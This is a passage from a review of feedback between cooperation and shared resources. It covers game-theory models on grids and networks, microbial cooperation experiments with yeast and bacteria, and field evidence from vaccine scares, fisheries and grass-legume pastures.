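Most of the time the resource is poor and the population small. Occasionally a tight cluster of cooperators forms and grows, the resource recovers and the population booms. Defectors then invade the cluster, and the resource and population collapse again. These bursts of growth come at unpredictable intervals. When the resource changes quickly, the average population and resource are highest if between 1% and 10% of offspring mutate to the opposite strategy from their parent. Bursts are rare when there are fewer mutations, while more mutations break up the clusters. The bursts are also most regular at intermediate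 mutation rates.

With a slow resource, the grid can settle into many small clusters after an unpredictable number of bursts. The resource stays in good condition for a while after defectors invade, which gives the surviving cooperators time to recover. In the local model, by contrast, a fast resource keeps clusters small and stops distant parts of the grid from changing in sync. The effect of resource speed therefore depends on who shares the resource. The stable clusters also depend on a weak dilemma. When the cost of cooperating was 0.4, the system didn't settle at any of the speeds and mutation rates tested.

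### How many neighbours

Some effects of having few neighbours can be calculated without simulating a grid. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, use a version of the replicator equation for an infinite population in which everyone has d neighbours. This version adds (R+S−T−P)/(d−2) to the advantage of cooperating, which raises the incentives l0 and f0 by (l0+f0)/(d−2) each, and l1 and f1 by (l1+f1)/(d−2) each.

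For mirrored payoffs with T > R and P > S, Wang and colleagues prove that every path is still a closed loop, whatever the number of neighbours. The loops get faster, though, and with three neighbours a small loop in the running example takes about 17 time units instead of 30.

They leave unequal payoffs for future work, but the same term also covers that case. It multiplies f0·f1 − l0·l1 by d/(d−2), which is always positive. So if all four incentives are positive, the number of neighbours can't turn widening swings into shrinking ones or the reverse, but it does bring ρ closer to 1. In the earlier example with ρ = 3, having only three neighbours lowers ρ to 1.3, so the stays near the corners lengthen much more slowly.

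The number of neighbours can matter more if an incentive is negative. In the stag hunt from Lin and Weitz's grid, l0 rises from −0.5 to 0.5 with three neighbours, so rare cooperators can spread on bare ground. In an example from Wang and colleagues with R = 3.6, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, some starting points lead to endless loops and others to full grass with no defectors. The region of loops extends up to 62.5% cooperators in a well-mixed population and 87.5% with three neighbours. Their Monte Carlo method picks random starting points for the equations but doesn't simulate individuals, so it has no random extinctions.

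Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, model a network in which each link has its own resource, either rich or depleted. With the switching rates in their simulations, a link between two permanent cooperators is rich 73% of the time, and one between two permanent defectors is rich 30% of the time. Links tend to return to these levels, which damps the swings, as natural renewal does.

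When everyone is linked to everyone, the model reduces to four equations with a Hopf bifurcation. At one strength of selection, the population cycles between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection if 5% of updates change links, but stops cycling if 30% do. Sparse networks can suppress the oscillation and produce a steady, intermediate level of cooperation.

Sparse networks can also remove the dependence on the starting share of cooperators. When 70% of updates go to links, a fully connected population ends with no cooperators if it starts with 20% or fewer, and with no defectors if it starts with 40% or more. On a random network with ten links each, cooperation grew even from 1%. Betz and colleagues support these findings with simulations of 1,000 individuals on the fully connected network and 10,000 on the sparse ones, and with equations that track pairs of neighbours. The pair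 equations fit random networks better than square grids, where a user's neighbours often share other neighbours.

### Two villages and three pastures

Many real populations consist of groups whose members interact mostly with each other. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2024), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback in a Network with Two Communities*, extend the Weitz model to two such groups, which are like two villages that each have their own pasture and share a third. A parameter δ sets the weight of interactions between the villages, which take place on the shared pasture.

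Suppose the villages are identical and start in the same state. The village pastures and the shared pasture hold steady at different shares of cooperators unless their restoration ratios are equal, so at least one kind of pasture ends up full or bare. In one example with ρ = 0.8, θ is 8 on the village pastures and 5 on the shared one. If δ = 0.6, a ninth of the villagers cooperate, their own pastures are 81% full and the shared one is bare. If δ = 0.8, a sixth cooperate, their own pastures are full and the shared one is 15% full. Betz and colleagues derived the stability of these states, which again requires ρ to be below 1.

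Villages with different restoration ratios can behave in less orderly ways. In a run with δ = 0.31, cooperation rose in one village as it fell in the other, while the shared pasture stayed almost full. At δ = 0.4, the swings no longer had a recognisable period. These results come from numerical solutions of the equations, so they don't prove that the oscillations last forever or that the irregular ones are chaotic. They suggest that combined figures for the two villages could hide most of the change in each.

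The findings about finite, noisy and spatial populations have different kinds of support:

| Finding | Support |
|---|---|
| The three-individual rule gives the replicator equation | derived for large populations |
| Widening swings end in the loss of a strategy | follows from the rules, confirmed in simulations |
| Noise near a stable equilibrium has a variance proportional to carrying capacity | derived for large capacities, confirmed in simulations |
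| Fluctuating access steadies the equilibrium above k = 0.75 (s = 0.1, θ = 2) | derived for weak selection, with numerical integration |
| Fronts and moving clusters of cooperators | simulation only |
| Fast local resources end oscillation on a grid | simulation, with partial support from approximate equations |
| Irregular bursts with empty sites | simulation only |
| Closed loops persist with any number of neighbours above two | proved for infinite populations and mirrored payoffs |
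| Sparse networks suppress oscillation | approximate equations and simulation |
| Two communities oscillate out of step | numerical solutions only |

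## Laboratory experiments with microbes

Researchers can test the feedback loop in living populations of microbes, which reproduce fast enough for the share of cooperators to change within days and are small enough for a drop of liquid to hold millions. The best-studied case is yeast growing on sucrose, where the number of cooperators affects how fast the whole culture grows, and its density affects which strategy grows faster. In the main experiment, these two effects produced a spiral that settled to a steady state rather than a lasting cycle.

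### Yeast that share sugar

Budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grows best on glucose and fructose. To live on sucrose, it has to split the molecule into those two sugars with an enzyme called invertase, which is encoded by the gene SUC2. The enzyme sits just outside the cell membrane, so about 99% of the glucose and fructose diffuses away to other cells. Cells with a working SUC2 gene are therefore cooperators. Defectors, which microbiologists call cheaters, lack a working copy and live on the sugar that escapes from others without using resources to make the enzyme.

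When cells are scarce, the liquid contains almost no glucose, so cooperators grow slowly on the 1% they keep and cheaters grow even more slowly. When there are many cooperators, the liquid contains plenty of glucose and both strains grow fast, but cheaters grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. Population density therefore corresponds to the environmental state n, with a sparse culture as the depleted state and a dense one as the replete state. The incentive to lead, l0, is positive because even a lone cooperator keeps some of its sugar.

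Earlier experiments with this yeast reset every culture to the same density at the start of each growth cycle. This held n fixed from one cycle to the next, and the two strains usually settled at a stable mixture. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) instead diluted every culture by the same factor, so a culture that grew poorly started the next day with fewer cells.

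### Spirals in density and cooperation

Sanchez and Gore used one strain with SUC2 and one without it, each labelled with a fluorescent protein of a different colour. They grew the cultures in 200-microlitre wells, in a medium with 2% sucrose. After 23.5 hours, they measured the density of cells from the cloudiness of the liquid, and the share of each strain with a flow cytometer, which examines cells one at a time. They then transferred one part in 667 of the culture to fresh medium. A culture has to double about 9.4 times a day to keep up with this dilution.

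Cultures of cooperators alone either collapsed or quickly reached a stable density, depending on how many cells they started with. Four mixed cultures started with 5% to 50% cooperators and 1,000 to 10,000 cells per microlitre. When Sanchez and Gore plotted each culture's density against its share of cooperators, the paths were spirals, although the cultures' rises and falls had looked erratic.

They then ran 60 cultures for five days (about 50 generations) from a wide range of starting points, and another 60 for eight days from points near the equilibrium. Cultures that started with enough cells and enough cooperators spiralled in to about 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6% were cooperators. Those that started on the other side of this boundary died out. The share of cooperators rose in the dying cultures too, because cooperators outgrew cheaters, but neither type doubled the 9.4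 times a day needed to sustain the population.

The data therefore show a damped spiral. In *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on the experiment, Allen and Nowak (2013) wrote that such a loop should lead to cycling or spiralling. Eight daily measurements are too few to rule out a very small cycle around the equilibrium, but the cultures show no sign of one.

The model Sanchez and Gore fitted offers a possible reason the swings die out. Below a threshold density of cooperators, growth is slow and favours cooperators, while above it growth is fast and favours cheaters. Each day starts with a diluted culture, so the share of cooperators rises and then falls, and at equilibrium the two changes cancel. A culture that starts the day with extra cooperators reaches the threshold sooner and spends less time in the phase that favours them. A surplus of cooperators thus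 reduces their own advantage, which damps the swings, as it did on the pasture when leading outweighed following.

This also means the "equilibrium" is steady only from one day to the next. The density rises 667-fold within each day, and the daily measurements don't show any changes in the mix of strategies during that time.

Population density is an imperfect substitute for the resource in the basic model. In that model, the number of herders is fixed, the grass carries over the effects of past grazing, and there can be many herders on bare ground. In these cultures, little sugar always goes with few cooperators. Sanchez and Gore didn't track the glucose, and fresh medium replaced nearly all of it every day, so only the cells carried the effects of one day into the next.

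The strains also have a problem of the kind that Tarnita and Traulsen warned about. The cooperators have a defective copy of HIS3, a gene needed to make the nutrient histidine, while the cheaters have a working one. The medium supplied some histidine, but part of the cheaters' advantage could still come from making their own. This makes it harder to attribute the difference in growth to cooperation alone, though it doesn't affect the evidence for a loop.

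### A full culture with little margin

At the mixed equilibrium, the culture was only about 3% less dense than one made up entirely of cooperators. Someone who measured only density would conclude that the cheaters did almost no harm. Sanchez and Gore then made conditions worse, using six cultures of each type for each test:

| Change in daily dilution | Surviving cultures, cooperators only | Surviving cultures, mixed |
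|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then back to 667-fold | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden lasting rise to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Rise to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The number of cooperators explains the pattern. The preprint of the same paper gives the model's survival threshold for a culture of cooperators as 440 cells per microlitre at the usual dilution and 9,330 at the harsher one. The mixed equilibrium has about 5,000 cooperators per microlitre, well above the first threshold but well below the second. A culture of cooperators alone has 59,600, which is above both.

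The one-day shock leaves only one cell for every 48 that a normal dilution would leave. That is like starting an ordinary day after cutting the culture to 1/48 of its density, which leaves about 1,240 cooperators per microlitre in the pure culture and 104 in the mixed one. Only the first number is above 440. (The count isn't perfect. It implies that pure cultures could withstand shocks 12 times as strong, while in tests at ten strengths the difference was about fivefold.)

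The cultures could survive the slow change because a harsher environment favours cooperators. In the model, the cooperators' equilibrium share rises with the dilution factor, so ten days at 1,333-fold dilution gave the cultures time to build up the cooperators they needed for the next step.

### Where the theory puts the cycles

Sanchez and Gore's result matches one outcome of an older theory. In *Ecological public goods games*, Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) let the payoffs of a game determine birth rates, so that the population can grow, shrink or die out. Individuals form random groups with up to G places. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group's members. In a group of S members, a cooperator gets back r/S of its own contribution, so it gains from contributing only if S is smaller than r. When the population is sparse,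 many places stay empty, and the resulting small groups make cooperation worthwhile.

Let n be the population density and z = 1 − n the share of space that is empty. With x as the share of cooperators, the equations are

dx/dt = −z·x(1−x)·F(z)

dn/dt = n{z[b + x(r−1)(1−z^(G−1))] − d}

where b is the baseline birth rate, d is the death rate and

F(z) = 1 + (r−1)z^(G−1) − (r/G)(1−z^G)/(1−z)

F is the disadvantage of cooperating. If r is between 2 and G, F is positive in a crowded population and negative in a sparse one.

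F doesn't contain x, so the incentive to follow equals the incentive to lead. That would give neutral orbits in the pasture model, and it gave damped swings in the simple fishery, but here the density itself can be unstable. The game's benefit to the whole population is proportional to z(1−z^(G−1)), the empty space multiplied by the chance of having at least one partner. Extra individuals make partners easier to find but leave less room for offspring. In a sparse population the first effect is stronger, so a small increase in density raises everyone's birth rate, which increases density further. Ecologists call this an Allee effect.

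The equilibrium is stable if

d(1 − G·z^(G−1)) + b(G−1)z^G > 0

This always holds if b is larger than d. If b = 0, the Hopf bifurcation is at r = G[G^(1/(G−1)) − 1], which is 2.767 for groups of eight. The density at that point is 26% of the maximum. At higher values of r, small swings die out.

Stable limit cycles do exist below the threshold, but only in a tiny range of r. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in a correction to *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, show one at r = 2.76, only 0.3% below the threshold. If r falls a little further, the cycle widens quickly and disappears, and the population dies out. Setting b = 0 also allows negative birth rates, which make no biological sense. When Hauert and colleagues raised b just enough to prevent this, the stable cycles near the threshold disappeared for groups of seven or more. At b = 1, they found none for any group size.

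With G = 8, b = 1 and d = 1.2, the outcomes are:

| Multiplier r | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2.37 | extinction |
| 2.37 to 3.52 | damped spiral to a mixture, or extinction |
| 3.52 to 6.53 | mixture without oscillation near equilibrium, or extinction |
| Above 6.53 | cooperators only, or extinction |

In the last three rows, the population dies out if it starts with too few individuals or too many defectors. The yeast behaved as in the second row. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a limit cycle in a related model. The population in that model can also die out if the cycle grows wide enough to touch an unstable rest point.

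This theory suggests that yeast cultures, if they can cycle at all, are most likely to do so close to the point of collapse. Dilution removes cells much as deaths do, so a higher dilution factor would bring a culture closer to that point. In *Dynamics of a Producer-Freeloader Ecosystem on the Brink of Collapse*, Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2014) followed oscillating mixtures of producers and cheaters for over 100 generations under several conditions, and found that the dynamics slowed as the tipping point approached. Experiments looking for lasting cycles would therefore need to run longest near collapse.

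### When a collapse rescues cooperation

Scarcity can also help cooperators by separating them from cheaters. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, first simulated a version of the ecological public goods game. In the simulation, cheaters spread and the population collapses until many groups have only a few members. By chance, some groups contain only cooperators, and these grow the most. The population recovers, cheaters invade again, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

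They then engineered *Escherichia coli* bacteria to play a similar game. Cooperators release a signalling molecule that switches on a gene for tolerating the antibiotic gentamicin in themselves and their neighbours. Cheaters respond to the molecule but don't make it. In each round, the bacteria grew in separate wells for 15.5 hours, while the signal built up, and then spent 8.5 hours in gentamicin. The population at the end of the round was the total number of survivors from all the wells.

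The first round started with thousands of cells per well, 20% of them cooperators. The higher the dose, the worse the collapse. After the highest dose, the survivors were so few that spreading them over a new plate put less than one cell in the average well. A representative plate of 96 wells looked like this:

| Contents of well | Number of wells |
|---|---|
| Empty | 42 |
| Cheaters only | 45 |
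| Both | 5 |
| Cooperators only | 4 |

A well that started with only cooperators typically had 1,360 survivors after the second round. Counting the other wells as zero, four such wells would rebuild a population of about 5,400 cells, all cooperators. The rescue depended on a severe collapse, because a lower dose left more survivors and made cooperators less likely to end up alone.

Cooperators gain because they end up in better groups, so scarcity doesn't have to make them grow faster than cheaters in the same well, as it does in the yeast.

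The estimate of 5,400 combines the plate's composition with results from replica wells, though Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues also saw recovery in some plates that they followed to the end of the second round. The experiment covers one collapse and one recovery. The remaining step, a decline in the share of cooperators, occurred in separate cultures that started with 10% and 50% cooperators. Every step of the cycle therefore has experimental support, but only the simulation repeated the full cycle. Repeating it in the laboratory could be difficult, because mutants that resist gentamicin without the signal sometimes appear, and cheaters with this resistance no longer need cooperators. These mutants were rarer when the population was small and the dose was high.

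### Density under the experimenter's control

Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, tested one half of the feedback loop by controlling population density. They used another species of yeast, in which the shared benefit is sinking rather than sugar. Cooperators, called Snowflakes, grow slowly but form clusters that sink fast. Cheaters are single cells that grow faster but sink well only if they stick to a cluster. Each day, the researchers let the cultures settle for seven minutes and carried over only cells from the bottom of the tube to the next day.

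Diluting the cultures just before settling gave four relative densities, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with five populations at each, though one became contaminated, which left 19. Over 15 transfers, or about 60 generations, cheaters declined relative to cooperators at every density, but faster when cells were sparse. The fitted difference between the highest and lowest densities is about 16% per day, which adds up to roughly a tenfold difference in the ratio of cheaters to cooperators by the end. In a separate test of a single settling period, cheaters sank less well in sparse cultures, where they met fewer clusters, which may explain their faster decline. Density made no clear difference to how well Snowflakes sank.

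This is good evidence that density alone can change how much cells benefit from cheating. Growth can't confound the result, because the dilution came after the cells had grown. The result also extends the pattern from the sucrose experiments to a system where the cells don't share food.

The design rules out a cycle, however, because Zorrilla González and Travisano set the density themselves, so the mix of strategies couldn't affect it. The share of cooperators also rose at all four densities, whereas a cycle requires the share of cheaters to rise when cells are plentiful. Fitted curves suggest that some cheaters would persist at high density, but the curves extrapolate from 15 days in which cheaters steadily declined.

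### Repeated swings in viruses and bacteria

*Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* (Liu, Wild and West, 2023) compares results across microbes. In many laboratory experiments with bacteria, cheaters settle at a steady share, take over or disappear. In virus cultures, the cheaters are defective particles that multiply only with the help of complete viruses in the same cell. Their numbers commonly rise and fall in repeated cycles, which virologists call the von Magnus effect. Experiments with self-copying RNA molecules also show oscillations.

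These are real cycles of cooperation and cheating, but they are weaker evidence for the pasture model. In that model, defectors harm cooperators only through the resource, whereas a defective particle can suppress the complete virus so strongly that several theorists have used predator–prey equations to describe the two.

To explain why some systems oscillate, Liu and colleagues built a model of two competing strains in which cheaters do better when cooperators are dense. The strains settled at a fixed mixture without interruptions, but when the culture was diluted regularly, the share of cheaters fell after each dilution and rose again as the culture filled up. They conclude that cycles require both periodic bottlenecks and an effect of density on cheating.

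That conclusion is too general. Their equations include no death between dilutions, so both strains stop changing once the culture is full. Hauert and colleagues include a constant death rate and get limit cycles without any bottlenecks. Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles in the Weitz model to an assumed switch point, at which the advantage passes from one strategy to the other. But payoffs in the Weitz model change as gradually as the resource does, and the advantage also changes sides in Liu and colleagues' own model.

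The oscillation they found within each growth period also differs from an oscillating tragedy, because the experimenter's schedule sets its timing. Their model produced a second, closer type when they divided the population into many small groups that mixed only partly. Chance differences between the groups then caused noisy swings lasting 10 to 20 growth periods. An eight-day experiment with daily dilutions would cover less than one of these swings.

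Longer experiments have been done, but not with ordinary cheaters. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* (a 2025 preprint) describes two *E. coli* strains grown together for 90 days. One strain overproduces the nutrient methionine, which the other can't make and must get from the first. Their shares of the population oscillated when the periods of feast and famine were longer. The main record has one measurement every ten days, so it can't resolve cycles shorter than about 20 days.

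Liu and colleagues suggest comparing serial dilution with a chemostat, a vessel that continuously adds fresh medium and removes cells. Growing the sucrose yeast in a chemostat would eliminate the daily jump in density. If density and the share of cooperators still oscillated, the dilution schedule couldn't be the cause. A chemostat also doesn't discard nearly all the sugar once a day, so measuring the glucose would show whether it rises and falls separately from the number of cells, as the grass does in the basic model.

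## Evidence from people, fisheries and pastures

People, unlike yeast, can watch a resource, plan ahead and change the rules. For a cycle to reverse, users must still hold back more as the resource runs down. People sometimes do this in laboratory games, but those games either rule out a cycle or offer no immediate reward for restraint. Field records show collapses and recoveries, but scares, closures and changes in the number of users explain much of them. None of the studies below directly tests whether a cycle can sustain itself.

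### Games in which the stock carries over

In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (2021), Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues ran an online game for groups of 20 at universities in China and the United States. The shared stock started at half its maximum and regrew along a logistic curve. For up to 40 steps, players chose between a low harvesting effort and one 57% higher. They could see the stock, their own earnings, and the choice and earnings of one neighbour. In some games they could also see the share of their neighbours who cooperated.

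In half of the games, players earned money according to their own harvest. In the other half, two groups competed, and only the group with the larger total harvest got paid. The last column of the table follows from the game's equation for the stock:

| Players and reward | Share cooperating | Level at which the stock would settle |
|---|---|---|
| China, individual | about 20% | 0 |
| United States, individual | about 40% | 0.06 |
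| United States, shared goal | about 60% | 0.14 |
| China, shared goal | about 80% | 0.22 |

Half the players started as cooperators. With individual rewards, cooperation fell along with the stock, whereas a cycle requires cooperation to rise as the stock falls. Cooperation did rise when players had a shared goal. Scarcity can't explain this difference, because the stock fell in both cases. Even full cooperation would have lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3. Practice may explain part of the difference, since every group played its ten games with individual rewards first.

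According to *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources*, a summary of the published study, people tended to adjust their harvest as the resource declined. Some of that adjustment was automatic, because the game multiplied each player's effort by the stock.

Effort cost nothing, so defectors earned 57% more than cooperators at every level of the stock, though the absolute gap shrank as the stock fell. As with Hardin's herders, nobody gained by being the first to hold back, so the theory predicts collapse if players pursue immediate gains. Tu and colleagues would also have missed a late cycle, because they fitted a model in which the share of cooperators stays constant after a certain step.

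They also calculated how players could get the largest total harvest. If the game is neither very short nor very long, everyone should cooperate at first and then defect. A single rise and fall in cooperation could therefore come from players planning for an expected end to the game.

In *Sustainability as a dynamic game*, Buechel, Dubois and colleagues (2025) gave each of 282 participants 100 points. In every round, players kept some of their points as earnings and contributed the rest. In the main version, a group of four had to contribute at least half of its points to have the same number in the next round. If it fell short, everyone's endowment shrank in proportion, so an average contribution of 40% left each player with 80% as many points.

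Other participants played alone or in groups that needed to contribute only a quarter. The percentages below come from converting the paper's regression coefficients into shares of players:

| Version | Contributed close to the required share, round 1 and round 5 | Contributed almost nothing, round 1 and round 5 | Average endowment in round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, half required | 33%, 18% | 7%, 18% | 47 |
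| One player, half required | 59%, 50% | 1%, 6% | 65 |
| Four players, a quarter required | 34%, 29% | 4%, 7% | 74 |

Restraint weakened as the endowment shrank, especially in the main version. The rise in near-zero contributions looks like a modest race for what was left. Most players contributed intermediate amounts, and about 38% of groups in the main version met the requirement in both the first and fifth rounds. People playing alone also became less careful, so rivalry can't fully explain the decline.

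The design ruled out a cycle. Extra contributions didn't restore lost points, so the endowment could only stay level or fall. The requirement was also a fixed share of the endowment, so scarcity never made contributing relatively more attractive.

Sixty-four undergraduates showed more restraint as a shared resource became scarcer in a 20-round game played in groups of four. They withdrew "lab dollars" from a shared account that started at 32 and regrew between rounds, fastest when 14 to 18 remained. Each player could request up to 10 per round. If everyone had cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of the others, they would have emptied the account in the first round and received 8 each. The average player instead earned 62, compared with 84 under the best possible plan.

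Players withdrew about $0.20 less for every dollar missing from the account. The experimenters estimated by regression that the average withdrawal in round 10 was 5.0 from a balance of 32, where 4 would have been sustainable, and 2.6 from a balance of 20, where 3 would have been sustainable. People therefore overused a full account and let a depleted one recover, although restraint brought no immediate reward.

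This response is too fast to produce a cycle. A group that followed the regression exactly would leave 12 dollars in an account of 32 and 9.6 dollars in an account of 20, so most of the difference between a rich and a poor account would disappear within one round. Withdrawals at any given balance also rose by about 0.05 per round, and many groups emptied the account before the end.

### Vaccine scares

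Herd immunity is a shared resource too. Parents who vaccinate their children help maintain it, and others can benefit without accepting the cost or perceived risk of a vaccine. Skipping the vaccine looks safe while immunity is widespread and the disease is rare, but vaccination looks like the better choice when outbreaks return.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested this loop on two scares in England and Wales. One concerned the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s, and the other the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in the 1990s. If x is the share of people who favour vaccination and L the number of reported cases, their equation for behaviour is

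dx/dt = κx(1−x)(L − ω)

Here κ sets how fast vaccination behavior changes, and ω is the number of cases at which vaccinating and not vaccinating look equally good. This is the replicator equation again, with vaccination spreading when L is above ω. A scare raises ω because people who think a vaccine is dangerous will accept it only if the disease is common. In the best fits, ω rose 27-fold at the start of the whooping cough scare and about fourfold at the start of the MMR scare.

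Coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point. Copying could explain the delay, since refusal has to spread from parent to parent. To explain the later recovery, Bauch and Bhattacharyya added a standard model of infection, so that vaccination and disease affected each other.

The forecasts are the best evidence for feedback. With data only up to 1977, the whooping cough model predicted later years badly. Adding the 1978 data, which included the first large outbreak, allowed it to predict both vaccination coverage and cases fairly well until 1988. Two more outbreaks followed between 1982 and 1987, each shortly before a small surge in vaccination. The model reproduced both surges, but it made them too large and put the first a year early.

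So people went back to vaccinating when the disease came back, much as restraint recovers when grass is poor. The evidence for the other half of the loop, that low disease reduces vaccination, is weaker. Bauch and Bhattacharyya imposed the rise and fall of ω from outside, so low disease didn't cause the scare in their model. Modelled coverage was almost steady before the scare and later returned to the same steady state. The fitted model therefore describes a stable system that oscillates somewhat as it recovers from a shock.

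Loss of trust alone might also explain the broad pattern. Bauch and Bhattacharyya tried five shapes for the path of ω, each with and without copying and feedback. The full model usually gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. But the most flexible path, which has five adjustable parameters, did better without copying or feedback in three of four comparisons. That path rises, levels off and falls in straight lines, so it can't reproduce the surges after outbreaks.

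*Attitudinal analysis of vaccination effects to lead endemic phases* applies similar reasoning to COVID-19. In its simulations, people avoid vaccination when they can rely on their neighbours' immunity, and infection returns in waves. New variants also made the real virus more infectious, so it is unclear from case numbers how much behaviour contributed to the waves.

Coverage can also change abruptly. In *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, 2,500 simulated people on a grid jump between universal vaccination and none as the relative cost of the vaccine changes. Vaccination returns only at a lower cost than the one at which it collapsed, so a population like this could remain unvaccinated after a scare has partly faded. A full swing down and back would require some outside change to raise the cost and then lower it.

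### Seals, herring and whales

The closest thing to a cycle in the fisheries studies comes from seal hunting. James Wilen's 1976 study of the North Pacific fur seal, reprinted as *Common Property Resources and the Dynamics of Overexploitation* (2018), offers a theory of how a competitive industry overuses a resource that nobody owns. Bjørndal and Conrad (1987), in *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery*, contrast his results with their own for North Sea herring. In Wilen's results the seal stock increased again after its decline, as it would on the "first loop" of a spiral towards equilibrium, but the herring stock showed no such increase.

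One loop is evidence that the hunters overshot, but it doesn't show that the swings would have continued. Later records can't show this either way, because these seals were managed under international agreements from 1911.

Nobody in Bjørndal and Conrad's model chooses between light and heavy fishing. Boats enter the fishery when it makes a profit and leave when it makes a loss:

B(t+1) = B(t) + k × profit in year t

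S(t+1) = S(t) + growth in year t − catch in year t

If the catch is proportional to both the number of boats and the fish stock, and everything adjusts continuously, the swings in boats and fish die out. With yearly steps, owners respond to last year's profits, and this delay can keep the swings going. In a numerical example where k is the number of boats that enter per unit of profit, the fishery settles down when k = 0.0001 and goes into a limit cycle when k = 0.000175. A fishery can therefore have a limit cycle without anyone changing strategy.

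For the herring, Bjørndal and Conrad used catches by Norwegian purse seiners, boats that surround a school of fish with a net, from 1963 to 1977. The formula they fitted was

catch = 0.0616 × B^1.36 × S^0.56

The stock exponent of 0.56 means halving the stock reduces each boat's catch by only about a third. Herring gather in schools that boats can still find when few fish are left, so owners had little reason to leave. The fleet exponent of 1.36 means doubling the fleet raises each boat's catch by 28% if the stock stays the same. Bjørndal and Conrad think this is because crews share information about where the schools are.

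In the fishery model of Tilman and colleagues, cycles are possible because fishers benefit from doing what others do. The herring data suggest that such a benefit can be large, but they concern the gain from joining a bigger fleet, while cycles in the model depend on a gain from using the more common fishing method.

At 1975 prices and costs, the fitted equations have an unstable equilibrium at about 430,000 tonnes of herring and 393 boats. An extra 1,000 tonnes of herring adds about 585 tonnes to a year's growth but only 389 tonnes to the same fleet's catch, so the surplus keeps growing until more boats arrive. At those prices and costs, the fishery therefore could not have spiralled in to this equilibrium. Schooling removes the damping found in the simple fishery, where the catch falls in proportion to the stock.

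The herring stock was still falling when Norway and the European Economic Community closed the fishery at the end of 1977. Bjørndal and Conrad simulated what might have happened if it had stayed open. In their simulation, with a price of 2,000 kroner per tonne from 1978 and unchanged costs, the herring died out in 1983. The ban lasted until 1981, and scientists estimated the 1983 stock at 600,000 tonnes. A graph of the stock alone would look like an oscillating tragedy, with a collapse followed by a recovery, but the fish recovered under a ban.

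*Navigating the Commons* (Yun, 2025) uses a much longer record of American whaling firms, from 1804 to 1909, when nobody regulated the hunt. In Yun's model, firms enter, leave and invest in capacity. They harm one another by depleting the whales and by crowding each other. Crowding makes it less profitable to go where others go, the reverse of what happened with herring. Yun uses the model to estimate the cost of this harm, which is a separate question from whether whaling cycled.

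### Grasses and legumes

Tilman and colleagues argue that mixtures of grasses and legumes should be prone to cycles. Legumes such as clover house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Legumes do well on poor soil, but some of the nitrogen gradually becomes available to neighbouring grasses, which can use it without using their own resources to produce it. As grasses take over, the soil loses nitrogen and legumes regain the advantage.

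In the equations, nitrogen replaces the pollutant, legumes are the high emitters, x is the share of grass, and n = 1 means soil with the least nitrogen. Tilman and colleagues expect all four incentives to be positive. They also expect following to outweigh leading, because an established species usually spreads more easily than a few newcomers can establish themselves. The follow-to-lead ratio ρ would then be above 1. They expect the feedback to be slow enough for a cycle because legumes limit how fast nitrogen leaks into the soil.

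Inferring ρ > 1 from establishment is plausible but uncertain. If plants compete most strongly with their own species, or share pests with it, being rare is an advantage. That would raise the incentives to lead, and the mixture could settle into a steady state.

The model poses a problem for the argument about leakage. In the equation dn/dt = εα(x − n), the speed depends on α, the rate at which nitrogen disappears from the soil. The amounts that the plants release don't appear in the equation and only determine how much nitrogen the soil has at the two extremes. Less leakage brings these extremes closer together, which makes the soil matter less to the competition and a cycle less likely. A long delay before dead plants release their nitrogen could still help cause a cycle, as delays do in other models.

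Tilman and colleagues derive their prediction from these expected incentives and don't test it with pasture measurements. They do cite findings on rhizobia, bacteria that fix nitrogen for legumes. Abundant nitrogen favours strains that fix less of it, and scarce nitrogen favours strains that fix more. A cycle requires this kind of reversal, but so does a stable mixture of strains.

Four kinds of plot would measure the incentives directly:

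| Soil | Plants | Growth difference to measure | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low nitrogen | a few legumes among grasses | legumes minus grasses | l1 |
| Low nitrogen | a few grasses among legumes | legumes minus grasses | f1 |
| High nitrogen | a few grasses among legumes | grasses minus legumes | l0 |
| High nitrogen | a few legumes among grasses | grasses minus legumes | f0 |

Researchers would have to hold the nitrogen level steady during each measurement. They could then use all four incentives and the rate at which soil loses nitrogen to calculate whether the mixture should cycle, before observing it for years.

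### Other causes of a field cycle

A record in which a resource repeatedly declines and recovers could have several explanations:

| Possible cause | How it produces swings | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | weather changes growth or access on a fixed calendar | the period changes when the resource grows faster |
| Prices | users work harder when the product is worth more | effort still swings while prices stay constant |
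| Policy | closures, fines or campaigns change what users do | turning points come without any change in policy |
| Natural predators | the stock and its predators drive each other | similar stocks that nobody harvests stay steady |
| Number of users | people join when profits are high and leave when they are low | the number of users stays constant |

More than one of these can operate at once. In the herring fishery, the number of boats, the price and the ban all changed within 20 years.

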